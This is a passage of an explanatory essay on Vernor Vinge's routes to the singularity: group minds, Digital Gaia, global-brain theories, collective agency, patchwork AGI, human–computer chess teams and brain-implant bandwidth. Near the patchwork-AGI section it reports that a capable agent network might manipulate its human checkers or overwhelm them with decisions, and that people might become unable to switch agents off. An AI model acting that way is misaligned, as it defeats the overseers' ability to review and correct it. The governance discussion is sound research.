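For the worldwide case, Vinge drew on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who held that cooperation between organisms drives much of evolution. He credited her with a view of the whole biosphere as a data processor, and he thought the internet was repeating this a million times faster, with millions of agents of human intelligence. The analogy is imperfect because people on a network can copy a wrong answer as easily as a right one, while in nature a bad solution tends to die with the organism that carries it.

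Vinge wrote that even an internet that wakes up along with all of humanity could look like a nightmare. He cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the people of Earth.

In Vinge's later descriptions, this route required less and less of an awakening. In a list of paths to the singularity, Vinge (2005) still imagined an internet with "unquestioned life and intelligence". But in the same talk he said that humanity as a whole was already a greater-than-human source of wisdom, and by that standard the route had succeeded before anyone built a computer. In the 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, the route requires only that humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, become effective enough to be considered a superhuman being.

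In 2012 he gave a talk on "group minds". His host explained in *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds* that he meant technologies that let ordinary people solve problems together at a new speed and scale, not literally merged minds like those of the Tines in his novels. Vinge sorted these groups by their size (from two people to seven billion), how long they last, how quickly they can change their goals, and who governs them. Some might have members who do not know they belong. On the whole he welcomed very large groups with broad aims, but he feared that a nationalistic group in a big country might take over the policies of the government that had encouraged it.

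### Digital Gaia

Vinge also described a version of the network route in which people play little part. In 1993 he wrote that if networking spread far enough into embedded systems (the small processors inside cars, appliances and other devices), it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole" had suddenly woken. By 2005 he listed such systems as a separate path, which he later named Digital Gaia. The name recalls James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the Earth is a living organism that regulates its own temperature and atmosphere.

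In Vinge's 2008 definition of Digital Gaia, the network of embedded microprocessors becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. Two years later he described its ingredients as sensors, logic and effectors (devices that act on the world, such as motors and valves), all networked and extremely widespread, in people's bodies as well as in everything they make. He considered this a "clearcut, credible path" to the singularity. As an example, he cited a novel by Karl Schroeder in which motes of dust evolve an aircraft on the spot when asked for one. When journalists compared the singularity to a religious apocalypse, he replied that animism, the belief that ordinary things have spirits, was a better comparison for Digital Gaia.

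Vinge expected more from the machine side because even the best networks can connect only a few billion people, while the number and power of the machines can keep growing.

Vinge's notes for that talk do not explain how so many small processors would begin to reason. A network of thermostats and valves can keep a building at a steady temperature for decades without reasoning. Embedded processors are now extremely common, but most do a narrow job for one owner. Connecting them to a powerful AI model may make them act much more cleverly, but the intelligence would then come from the model, so this would be the computer route with extra sensors and motors.

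### How a network might think

The most detailed account of how people and computers might think together comes from writing on the "global brain". Peter Russell, a British physicist, coined the phrase in 1982. Francis Heylighen is a Belgian researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he finds three older ideas behind the concept: society as a living organism, a universal encyclopedia, and a collective consciousness above that of individuals.

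Some early enthusiasts argued that because the brain was thought to have about ten billion neurons and the world's population was approaching ten billion, humanity might soon pass a threshold at which a new level of mind appears. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy and points out that the usual estimate for neurons is now 100 billion. Even a perfect match would not explain why a higher mind should emerge.

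Heylighen defines distributed intelligence in *The Global Brain* as an ability to solve problems that arises from the coordinated interactions of many people and their technology, and is not located in any one person or computer. His own standard is that the network acts as a brain if it makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers new ideas, with nobody in control of the whole.

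The process he proposes is stigmergy, in which one agent changes a shared environment and the change prompts another agent to act. The basic example in Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) is a trail through tall grass. The first animal flattens some stalks, the next follows because walking there is easier, and eventually a clear path forms, although none of the animals meant to cooperate.

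Some forms of stigmergy rank options that already exist. Ants that find food leave a chemical trail, which attracts more ants, which strengthen the trail. Heylighen saw the same process in PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, which treats a link from one web page to another as a sign of importance. In its standard form, the rank of a page p is

R(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ R(q)/L(q)

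where N is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page q that links to p, L(q) is the number of links on q, and d is usually 0.85. A page with a rank of 0.1 and two links therefore adds 0.0425 to the rank of each page it links to. With ten links, it would add only 0.0085 to each. The people who make links are just writing their own pages, but together they produce a ranking that helps strangers find things.

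Other forms create something new. A wasp adds a cell to a nest according to what other wasps have already built. Wikipedia's contributors, most of whom never meet, similarly respond to the text others have left. Heylighen compared ranking to the unconscious strengthening of connections in a brain, and shared writing to conscious thought, in which a person puts an idea into words and then reacts to the words.

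He and his student Johan Bollen also designed a way for the web to learn from its readers. Software would strengthen the links people often follow, weaken the rest, and add shortcuts where many readers take the same long path. As of the 2007 chapter, nobody had applied it to the whole web. PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* describes a later model in which "challenges" (problems, questions or opportunities) pass from agent to agent, and a link grows stronger whenever an agent benefits from what arrives along it.

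Such systems learn what their users reward, which may differ from what is true or useful to everyone. People, unlike neurons, also have private interests, so someone who wants a higher ranking can set up worthless pages that link to the real one. Heylighen recognised the general problem of free riders, who take from a group and contribute nothing, and concluded that humanity cannot yet be considered a single organism. He offered two answers. The first is that people in close contact press each other to follow common rules. The second is that people lose little by sharing knowledge, so they have little to gain by withholding it. The second answer explains Wikipedia quite well. The first has a drawback, because pressure to conform works just as well on dissenters who are right.

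For a thinking network to bring on a singularity, it would also have to keep improving itself. Heylighen used a model by Andrey Korotayev and colleagues, in which N is the world's population and T is the productivity of its technology:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

Here a, b and c are constants. The population grows towards bT, the number of people that technology can support. Technology improves faster when there is more of it and when there are more people to improve it. If the population stays close to its limit, N is roughly bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². Each doubling of technology then takes half as long as the last, and T becomes infinite at a finite date.

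The model accounts for over 99 per cent of the variation in world population between 500 BC and 1962, but it breaks down after that because people began to have smaller families. Once N is constant, the second equation gives only ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time. Heylighen suggested that healthier and better-educated people could keep the acceleration going, since each would innovate more. That may help for a while, but education can presumably add only so much. Vinge had this limit on the human side in mind in 2010.

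### Better answers without a mind

A group can be much cleverer than its members without having any aims of its own. Suppose that 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and that their errors are independent. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle in the eighteenth century. The voters need not talk to each other or want the same thing, but if they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

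Voting works less well for deciding what to want, as Condorcet also found. Suppose one person ranks three plans X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The group's preferences run in a circle even though each member's are consistent. The group therefore fails one of the conditions for treating it as a single agent, although it might still be excellent at judging facts.

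Experiments with real groups have mostly measured ability. The best known are in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), by Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues, who put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave the groups varied tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of two studies a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the differences in performance. Intelligence tests on individuals show a similar pattern. The group factor was only weakly related to members' own intelligence, with a correlation of 0.15 for their average score and 0.19 for the highest. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and when they shared the talking more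 evenly.

Later studies disagree about what the factor is. In *Smart groups of smart people* (2017), Bates and Gupta tested 312 people in three studies and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. They found no benefit from more equal turns in conversation. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), Riedl, Kim and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 5,000 people. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skills did. Woolley co-wrote the paper, so this was not an independent check. Some general group ability now seems fairly well supported, but how far it differs from having clever members is less certain.

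None of this comes close to a network that wakes up. The experiments compare groups with each other, so a high score does not show that a group beat its best member, let alone that it was superhuman. The experimenters also chose the tasks, so the results cannot show whether a group would develop its own aims.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emergent capabilities from emergent goals. A termite colony has the emergent capability of building a mound, which no single termite can do. It also makes sense to say that the colony has the goal of building a mound, if that helps predict what the colony will do, even though no termite has that goal.

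Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) turn this idea into a mathematical test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They begin with a detailed causal model in which every member makes its own decisions, then ask whether a simpler model, with one decision-maker pursuing one goal, makes the same predictions, including about what happens when somebody intervenes. If it does, the group counts as a collective agent. Anything can be described as maximising a constant quantity, so a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least some different circumstances.

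Their main example is a common design for learning programs, with two parts called an actor and a critic. The critic learns a function q(a) that predicts the reward r from each action a, and its only aim is to predict accurately. The actor's only aim is to choose the action with the highest prediction. Neither part pursues the reward itself. But a critic that predicts well has q(a) = E[r | a], the average reward from action a, so the actor chooses

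a* = argmax_a q(a) = argmax_a E[r | a]

and the pair behaves exactly like one agent that maximises reward. Two parts with different aims have formed a unified agent with a third aim. This makes the single-agent picture easier to satisfy than it may seem, because a network could in principle act as one agent even if none of its members shared its goal.

Usenet probably fails the test. If we suppose that Usenet wanted computers to run, we can predict that somebody will answer a question about a fault, but we can predict the same thing from the fact that some administrators like helping. A company is a better candidate, since it often follows the same strategy after the people who devised it have left. Jørgensen and his co-authors also measure how far different voting systems turn voters into a collective agent. In their account, collective agency is a matter of degree, so a network need not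 wake up at any particular moment.

### Machines as most of the nodes

AI agents remove the limit on the number of nodes. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that better chips, higher spending and better algorithms together increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, people could run ten billion copies of an AI system, more than the human population, for every copy they can run today. In Korotayev's equations, N would start to rise again. However, the equations assume that additional members make additional discoveries, which is less obvious for copies than for people.

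*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of how such a network might become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do. It describes a "patchwork AGI", a network of agents that each fall short of general intelligence but have complementary skills, whereas most safety research assumes that AGI will first appear in one system. To produce a financial report, for instance, one agent divides up the work, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

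They expect this largely for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models and software to coordinate them. Common communication standards let agents from different makers find and hire one another. General ability might then build up slowly, or appear suddenly when somebody introduces a better program for distributing tasks. The sudden version is close to Vinge's network that wakes up, except that its parts need not include human users.

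The patchwork argument has lost some force since December 2025. It started from the uneven skills of individual models, most of which could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Within a year, according to Genewein and colleagues, one project had ported about 500,000 lines of code to another programming language in under two weeks. They also observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, since the "specialists" may be the same general model with different instructions. In that case the gain comes from many agents working at once, as with OpenAI's ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. Real specialists may still be cheaper, but a network is less necessary when one model can do most of the jobs.

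*From AGI to ASI* starts a step later, with agents that already match humans, and considers whether large groups of them could become superintelligent. The agents might be coordinated by prices in a market or by central control. Central control might work better than it does among people, because a machine in charge could communicate directly with every member and would need few layers of management. Specialisation could also free resources for more agents and further specialisation, letting the group improve in a loop. The report leaves open how much a group of similar models gains by working together. This matters in light of Condorcet's calculation, because copies of one model are likely to share many of its mistakes, and a million of them may be little more reliable than one on a question that the model gets wrong.

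There is still little evidence that networks of AI agents develop goals. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots that shift the political views of a social network's users, although each bot only filters content or tries to keep people engaged. In February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. According to *Agentic Microphysics* (2026), groups of language-model agents can develop shared conventions and biases, and social influence can make their decisions worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports Riedl's finding that agents formed goal-directed groups, with stable roles that nobody had assigned, when their instructions told them to consider what the others might do. This is a step towards collective agency, but Riedl had prompted the agents to think about each other, and dividing up a given task takes much less agency than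 choosing a new one.

The recent work also gives people a smaller role than Vinge, who made them part of the mind itself and saw their intelligence as the main thing the network had to offer. Hammond and his co-authors focus mainly on AI agents that act on people's behalf, and people appear mostly as those who deploy the agents or suffer the consequences. In the patchwork picture, people chiefly coordinate and check the work. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a network in which agents set the goals and hire human experts for narrow tasks or physical work. They count this as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, because human help makes general ability easier to reach.

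Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, come closest to Vinge's view. They expect billions of people and a much larger number of AI agents to work in shifting combinations that always include people. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy, and in that sense the system was more intelligent than the scribe. They cite Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity and reject the picture of the singularity as "a single, titanic mind". This is a little unfair to him, since his second route already had people and machines thinking together. The difference is that Vinge thought the network might become one entity, whereas they expect something more like a growing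 city.

As part of their evidence, they report that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each produce something like a debate between points of view as they work through a problem, and that strengthening this debate makes the answers more accurate. This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but weaker evidence that the next leap will come from a society of separate minds, because the whole debate takes place in one model. A company could build a single very powerful machine with a society inside it, which is roughly how Vinge imagined a strongly superhuman mind.

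Evans and his colleagues want institutions to keep such a society in order, much as a court depends more on the roles of judge and jury than on who fills them. Tomašev and his colleagues propose closed or partly closed markets for agents, in which every agent has a verified owner, harmful behaviour costs money, and automatic circuit breakers stop trading when activity surges. To detect a patchwork AGI, they would look for groups that regularly solve problems that no single member could solve, and for stable clusters of agents with unusually high-bandwidth links. Vinge had suggested using bandwidth to tell one self from another, though for ethics rather than monitoring.

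Tomašev and his co-authors argue that a network may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because messages and payments between agents are easier to inspect than the inside of a model. This holds only while people can keep up with the agents' activity. They acknowledge that a capable network might manipulate its human checkers or send them far more decisions than they could review. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to turn them off.

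## People linked closely to computers

The interface route needs only one person and one closely linked computer. Researchers were trying to link people and computers more closely decades before Vinge's essay, though most of them wanted to make people more capable and were not thinking of a singularity.

### From Ashby to Engelbart

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave the idea a precise form in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He treated solving a problem as selecting one answer from many candidates. Selecting one item from N takes log₂ N bits of information, or about 20 bits for a million items. A person can do only so much selecting in a day, but a machine can do far more if the person tells it how to recognise a good answer. The machine then generates candidates, tests them and stops when one passes. The mathematical results of 2026 were produced in much the same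 way, with AI agents generating the candidates and a proof checker testing them.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people and computers to work in closer partnership. For *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) he tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, for instance by looking things up and plotting graphs. He proposed that computers take over this work while people set the goals and judge the results. He expected the partnership to be temporary, because machines would one day do most thinking alone. He suggested five years to develop it and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred.

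In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person and their language, tools, methods and training as a single system. Better or worse tools could change what someone was able to think through. Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and measured how much it slowed down writing. His laboratory later built the computer mouse and early forms of linked documents, using each tool to make the next. This looks like a slow form of runaway self-improvement, although Eliezer Yudkowsky, a central writer on AI risk, later argued that the gains fed back too weakly to start one.

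### Why Vinge thought it would be easier

Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. "In humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved", he wrote. Evolution has already produced creatures that see, learn and want things, so anyone who builds on a person doesn't have to develop those abilities. He believed AI researchers would first have to work out what people really are and then build machines that are all of that.

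The first half of this argument is sound, but AI researchers got around the second by training large networks on data. The networks acquired many human abilities without the researchers understanding how people come by them. The deeper kinds of amplification turned out to require the knowledge Vinge hoped to do without, since nobody can add a new part to a brain without knowing a good deal about how the brain works.

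Vinge also offered a precedent he called conjectural, the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's suggestion that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. In that theory, biological life eventually replaced the crystal-based kind, which slightly undercuts the hope that people would remain in charge.

Most of the projects Vinge listed were modest. One was to involve people in problems that programmers usually leave to the machine, such as hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by making one small improvement after another. Such a program can get stuck at the top of a low hill, where every small step leads down. A person looking at a good display of the whole landscape might notice a higher hill elsewhere. Such a display is hard to make when the problem has hundreds of dimensions, but Vinge thought the attempt could produce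 some very interesting tools.

In art, Vinge wanted tools that merged human and computer abilities instead of labour-saving aids, and he praised the work of Karl Sims. In Sims's programs, the computer produced variations of a picture, a viewer picked the ones worth keeping, and the computer varied those again. The person does the selecting, which reverses Ashby's division of labour. This makes sense when people know what they like but cannot write down a test for it.

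Vinge also asked for computer access that did not tie people to a desk, which smartphones have since provided. He complained that existing decision-support systems were "oracular", meaning that the program gave advice and the user accepted or rejected it. He wanted users to guide the program as well.

### Chess teams

Chess is the best test of Vinge's proposals, because players keep score and the machines went from beatable to unbeatable within a few decades. In 1993 he noted that programs already played better than almost all humans, and he asked how much work had gone into using that power to help a human play even better. He suggested that some tournaments admit human-computer teams, hoping this would do for intelligence amplification what admitting computers had done for AI.

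In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, world chess champion Garry Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each man could consult a chess program during play. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Kasparov later wrote that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible, because a tool that supplies the same skill to both players helps the player who had less of it more.

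In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that was open to any mixture of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with strong machines. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who ran three ordinary computers at once. Kasparov attributed their success to their process, because they knew how to query their programs and how to choose between them when they recommended different moves. One tournament cannot establish this as a general rule, but it shows that a person could contribute something other than strength at chess.

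The contribution did not last. Freestyle teams still seemed to have an edge in 2014, when Kevin Kelly, the journalist who had interviewed Vinge for *Wired*, counted 53 wins for mixed teams and 42 for unaided programs at one large event. Three years later AlphaZero, a program by the company DeepMind that had learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program in a match of 100 games without losing one. The strongest programs now have ratings of around 3,600, against about 2,850 for the best human players. The rating system predicts a player's average score from the difference D between the two ratings:

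E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With a rating difference D of 750, the human would score a little over one point in a hundred games. The comparison is rough because programs and people earn their ratings against different opponents, but only an enormous error would change the conclusion. When a human partner disagrees with such a program, the human is nearly always wrong, and a single bad override can lose a game.

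The main correspondence chess federation allows players to use computers and gives them days for each move. At the highest level, nearly all games are now draws. This also suggests that skilled people can no longer find much that their opponents' programs have missed. The draws don't quite prove it, because perfect play in chess may lead to a draw, in which case even a much better team couldn't show that it was better.

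Human help probably stopped making chess computers stronger in the later 2010s, though no single event marks the change. Teams of people and computers therefore had an advantage over computers alone for about twenty years, close to the fifteen that Licklider tentatively estimated for human-computer symbiosis as a whole.

### Teams outside chess

For other kinds of work, the fullest evidence up to 2023 comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They searched more than 5,000 papers for experiments that measured performance on the same task by people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons.

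Their measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. The combinations did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, a fairly large gain. But they did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone, with a g of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The second comparison is the one that matters for the interface route, because if a combination does better than people but worse than its machine alone, adding the person has made the result worse.

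The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is the oracular arrangement Vinge had complained about.

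In one experiment in their sample, participants had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. If, for illustration, the AI and the people made errors independently, and people kept any answer on which both agreed, the two would have disagreed on about 48 per cent of the reviews. Always siding with the AI would have settled 69 per cent of those disagreements correctly, but the participants would have managed only about 60 per cent. Choosing the right answer every time they disagreed would have raised the team's accuracy to 88 per cent, so the AI and the people had different knowledge to contribute, but the participants lacked a good way to tell whose answer to use. When the same researchers tested the classification of bird photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time,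 the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent.

The results also depended on the kind of task. Teams' performance fell when they had to choose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and appeared to rise when they had to create something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The apparent gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer had no significant effect, despite extensive research on both. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the work in advance, as Licklider had recommended. They showed a small average gain, but three experiments are too few to be sure of it.

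These results are a poor guide to how well the best possible teams could perform. The participants included crowdworkers and students, and few probably had the long training that Engelbart considered part of the system. The analysis also left out tasks that neither side could do alone, where a superhuman combination would be most obvious. Every experiment appeared before mid-2023, and AI has become much stronger since then, so more tasks now belong to the group in which adding a person lowered the score.

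Stronger AI does not always make people unnecessary, however. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made from over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because people and machines made different kinds of mistakes, which partly cancelled out. Adding one AI model to a human group, or one person to a group of models, improved accuracy noticeably. This is another example of Condorcet's principle, and it avoids the problem in the hotel-review experiment because no individual has to decide whom to trust. It works only while the machines still make errors that people can correct, and it makes the group more accurate without making any doctor in it more intelligent.

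### Counting bits to and from the brain

Besides the screens and keyboards that chess players and doctors use, Vinge considered links that go directly into the nervous system. He began with artificial limbs connected to nerves, which he thought had obvious commercial uses. A link into the brain seemed feasible to him if the data rate was low, because people learn so flexibly that the electrodes might not need to reach exactly the right neurons. He thought even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick items from menus. Connecting to the optic nerve might allow about a million bits per second, but would require an enormous web of electrodes, placed with great precision.

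Comparing these figures with today's implants requires a way to count the bits in human behaviour. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, count only differences that matter to the task. A typist who hits a key slightly harder has not typed anything different. English is also very predictable, so each character carries only about 1 bit. An expert who types 120 words a minute therefore produces

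2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Finger speed does not limit the typist, since people are similarly slow when they only have to memorize something. In blindfold contests, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube before solving it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and a record-holder memorized one in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of roughly 12 bits per second. Memory champions who learn the order of a pack of cards manage about 18. The measurements that Zheng and Meister collected range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and they take 10 as typical.

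By the same count, speech implants have reached about half that. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface*, followed a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Electrodes in his brain pick up activity as he tries to speak, and a computer turns it into text. Over nearly two years he used the system for more than 3,800 hours and produced almost two million words, at an average of 56.1 words per minute, or about 4.7 bits per second. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, identifies him as Casey Harrell and adds that he could use the system without researchers present. The 99% figure comes from controlled tests.

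This speed is about a twentieth of the rate Vinge mentioned, but it was enough for Harrell to keep a full-time job. Producing two million words at that speed would take only about 580 hours, so he presumably spent most of his connected time reading, listening, thinking or moving a cursor. It is encouraging that a link can be useful at a much lower speed than Vinge thought necessary.

Other systems are in the same range. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) describes an implant that lets paralysed people type by attempting to move their fingers, at up to 22 words per minute, or nearly 2 bits per second. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports 40 words per minute, about 3.3 bits per second, for users of an implant from Elon Musk's Neuralink, which is aiming for 140 words per minute, the speed of conversation. The Straits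 Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (November 2026) describes a system from the University of California, Davis, that turns brain signals directly into a voice. A trained singer who had lost her voice to ALS used an implant to sing a scale.

Moving a cursor is faster. Tesla North reports that several Neuralink users have exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that able-bodied people reach with a mouse, and that one of them passed 10 within a week. These comparisons depend heavily on the test. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, ordinary mouse users reached only about 5 to 6 bits per second, while users of Brainfingers, a headband that needs no surgery, stayed below 0.5. The implants may well match a mouse, but researchers would have to give implant users and mouse users the same task to be sure.

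One figure is far above all of these. Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, tested a device from the company Paradromics in two sheep. They played the sheep very short tones and used a computer to identify each one from brain activity, with average rates of 202 and 230 bits per second. If the tones lasted 10 milliseconds and followed each other without a break, 200 bits per second would be 2 bits per tone, equivalent to always choosing correctly among four tones. This is an impressive test of the hardware, but the experimenters chose the tones, and the sheep were not trying to communicate. The first human user of the device began talking through it in 2026. Paradromics (2026) quotes her first freely chosen sentence, "Okay, I have a lot to say", but gives no bit rate for her speech.

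### How long it takes to send a book

A computer normally stores a long book of a million characters in about 8 million bits, at 8 bits per character. Because the characters are so predictable, the text contains only about a million bits of information by Zheng and Meister's count. The smaller figure is useful for describing what a person reads, and the larger one for describing what a cable carries when the file is sent.

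| Channel | Bits per second | Stored file (8 million bits) | Text itself (1 million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech implant used at home | 4.7 | 20 days | 2.5 days |
| Typical human behaviour | 10 | 9 days | 28 hours |
| Low-rate brain link proposed in 1993 | 100 | 22 hours | 3 hours |
| Optic-nerve link proposed in 1993 | 1 million | 8 seconds | 1 second |

Eyes already transmit information faster than the rate in the last row, without making learning superhuman. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each able to fire around 50 times a second and carry about 2 bits each time. Zheng and Meister therefore put its capacity at up to 100 million bits per second, a hundred times Vinge's figure. However, they estimate that people read at only 28 to 45 bits per second, so the book takes six to ten hours. Almost all of that delay comes after the information has reached the brain.

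Elon Musk has said that people need a faster connection to computers because fingers are too slow. In "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister predict that his brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why extra electrodes may bring diminishing returns. He distinguishes what an interface can record, what a computer can decode from the recording, and what the user means to express. More electrodes increase what can be recorded and usually what can be decoded. But when a person prepares to speak, their brain also contains words they are considering, suppressing or merely reading. The user has to choose among these words for the output to count as their own. A system that sent every word it could decode would be faster, but it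 would often send words the user had decided against.

Sending information into the brain meets a similar limit. In Jiang's example, a pianist's skill depends on hand size, finger strength and years of correcting mistakes by ear. Copying one pianist's brain activity into another person would not supply a matching body. He leaves open whether purely factual knowledge might be easier to transfer.

The 10-bit estimate works better as a description than as a law. All the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies and senses, so, as Jiang acknowledges, they cannot rule out a faster internal stream of thought. The estimate also depends on the method. One study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, three times the figure that Zheng and Meister get from a comfortable speed of narration. But even a rate ten times higher would be far below a million bits per second. The claim that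 an implant will close that gap requires evidence that the faster stream exists, and so far there is none.

### A superhuman person or a superhuman tool

Vinge remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence. But his wording requires the *user* to count as superhumanly intelligent, and it is hard to say exactly what that would take. If results alone were enough, a child with a calculator would be a superhuman arithmetician, and the interface route would already have succeeded in 1993.

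Comparing the pair with the machine alone helps show where the intelligence lies. If the machine does equally well without the person, as when a grandmaster relays a modern chess program's moves, the intelligence is in the machine and the case belongs to the computer route. If the pair does better than any human and also better than the machine alone, the person is contributing something. Cramton and Stephen, the 2005 freestyle chess champions, may have met that standard, but few people would call these two clever and very skilled computer users superhuman.

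In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a standard for when a tool becomes part of a mind. Their example is Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook functions as memory because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents automatically. An implant connected to an AI model could meet all these conditions, but the trust would be a problem. Otto wrote the notes himself, whereas the user of a superhuman AI would be trusting conclusions that came from elsewhere and that the user might be unable to check. Such trust can become overreliance, the term Vaccaro and colleagues use for relying too much on an AI's suggestions. As a person accepts the machine's answers more automatically, the machine better meets the standard for being part of the person's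 mind, but the person adds less to the result.

Understanding seems a better standard than trust. A mathematician who asks an AI for a proof and cannot follow it has a superhuman tool. A linked mathematician might instead see why the theorem is true, explain it, notice where the argument would break down, and ask a new question that no unaided person would have thought of. The machine's work would then be part of that person's thinking, and it would be reasonable to call them superhuman even if most of the computation took place in a data centre. No implant user has shown this kind of understanding. Current devices restore lost abilities, and their AI identifies the words the user means.

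Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, borrowed the novelist David Brin's idea that the computer could form a "neo-neocortex", an additional outer layer of the brain. It would supply as much processing power as the user wants, while the organic part would still supply desires and aims. This arrangement needs little bandwidth. By Ashby's arithmetic, 20 bits can pick one goal out of a million, which takes a person about two seconds at 10 bits per second. Giving orders to a very capable assistant needs equally little bandwidth. Matt Angle, the founder of Paradromics, expects implant users to "query and control AI models" more effectively before long, which describes using a tool.

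Vinge's own idea of using bandwidth to tell one self from another sets a much stricter test. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain. If each carries around 10 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's estimate for a neuron in the cortex, together they could carry about 2 billion bits per second. That is 2,000 times what Vinge expected from the optic nerve. Bandwidth cannot be the only factor, however. Surgeons have cut this connection in some patients with severe epilepsy. In some experiments, each half of the brain then behaves as if it did not know what the other had seen, but the patients mostly live as one person. The two halves still share a body, a history and deeper connections in the brain. An adult with a new implant would share none of these with the computer at first, though a shared history might develop over years of use.

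The person's share of the thinking could shrink in the meantime. Vinge admitted in 2010 that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, meaning that the organic part could not keep up. If engineers improve the computer every year and the brain stays the same, the computer will do more and more of the thinking, and the person may eventually contribute as little as a person paired with a chess computer does now.

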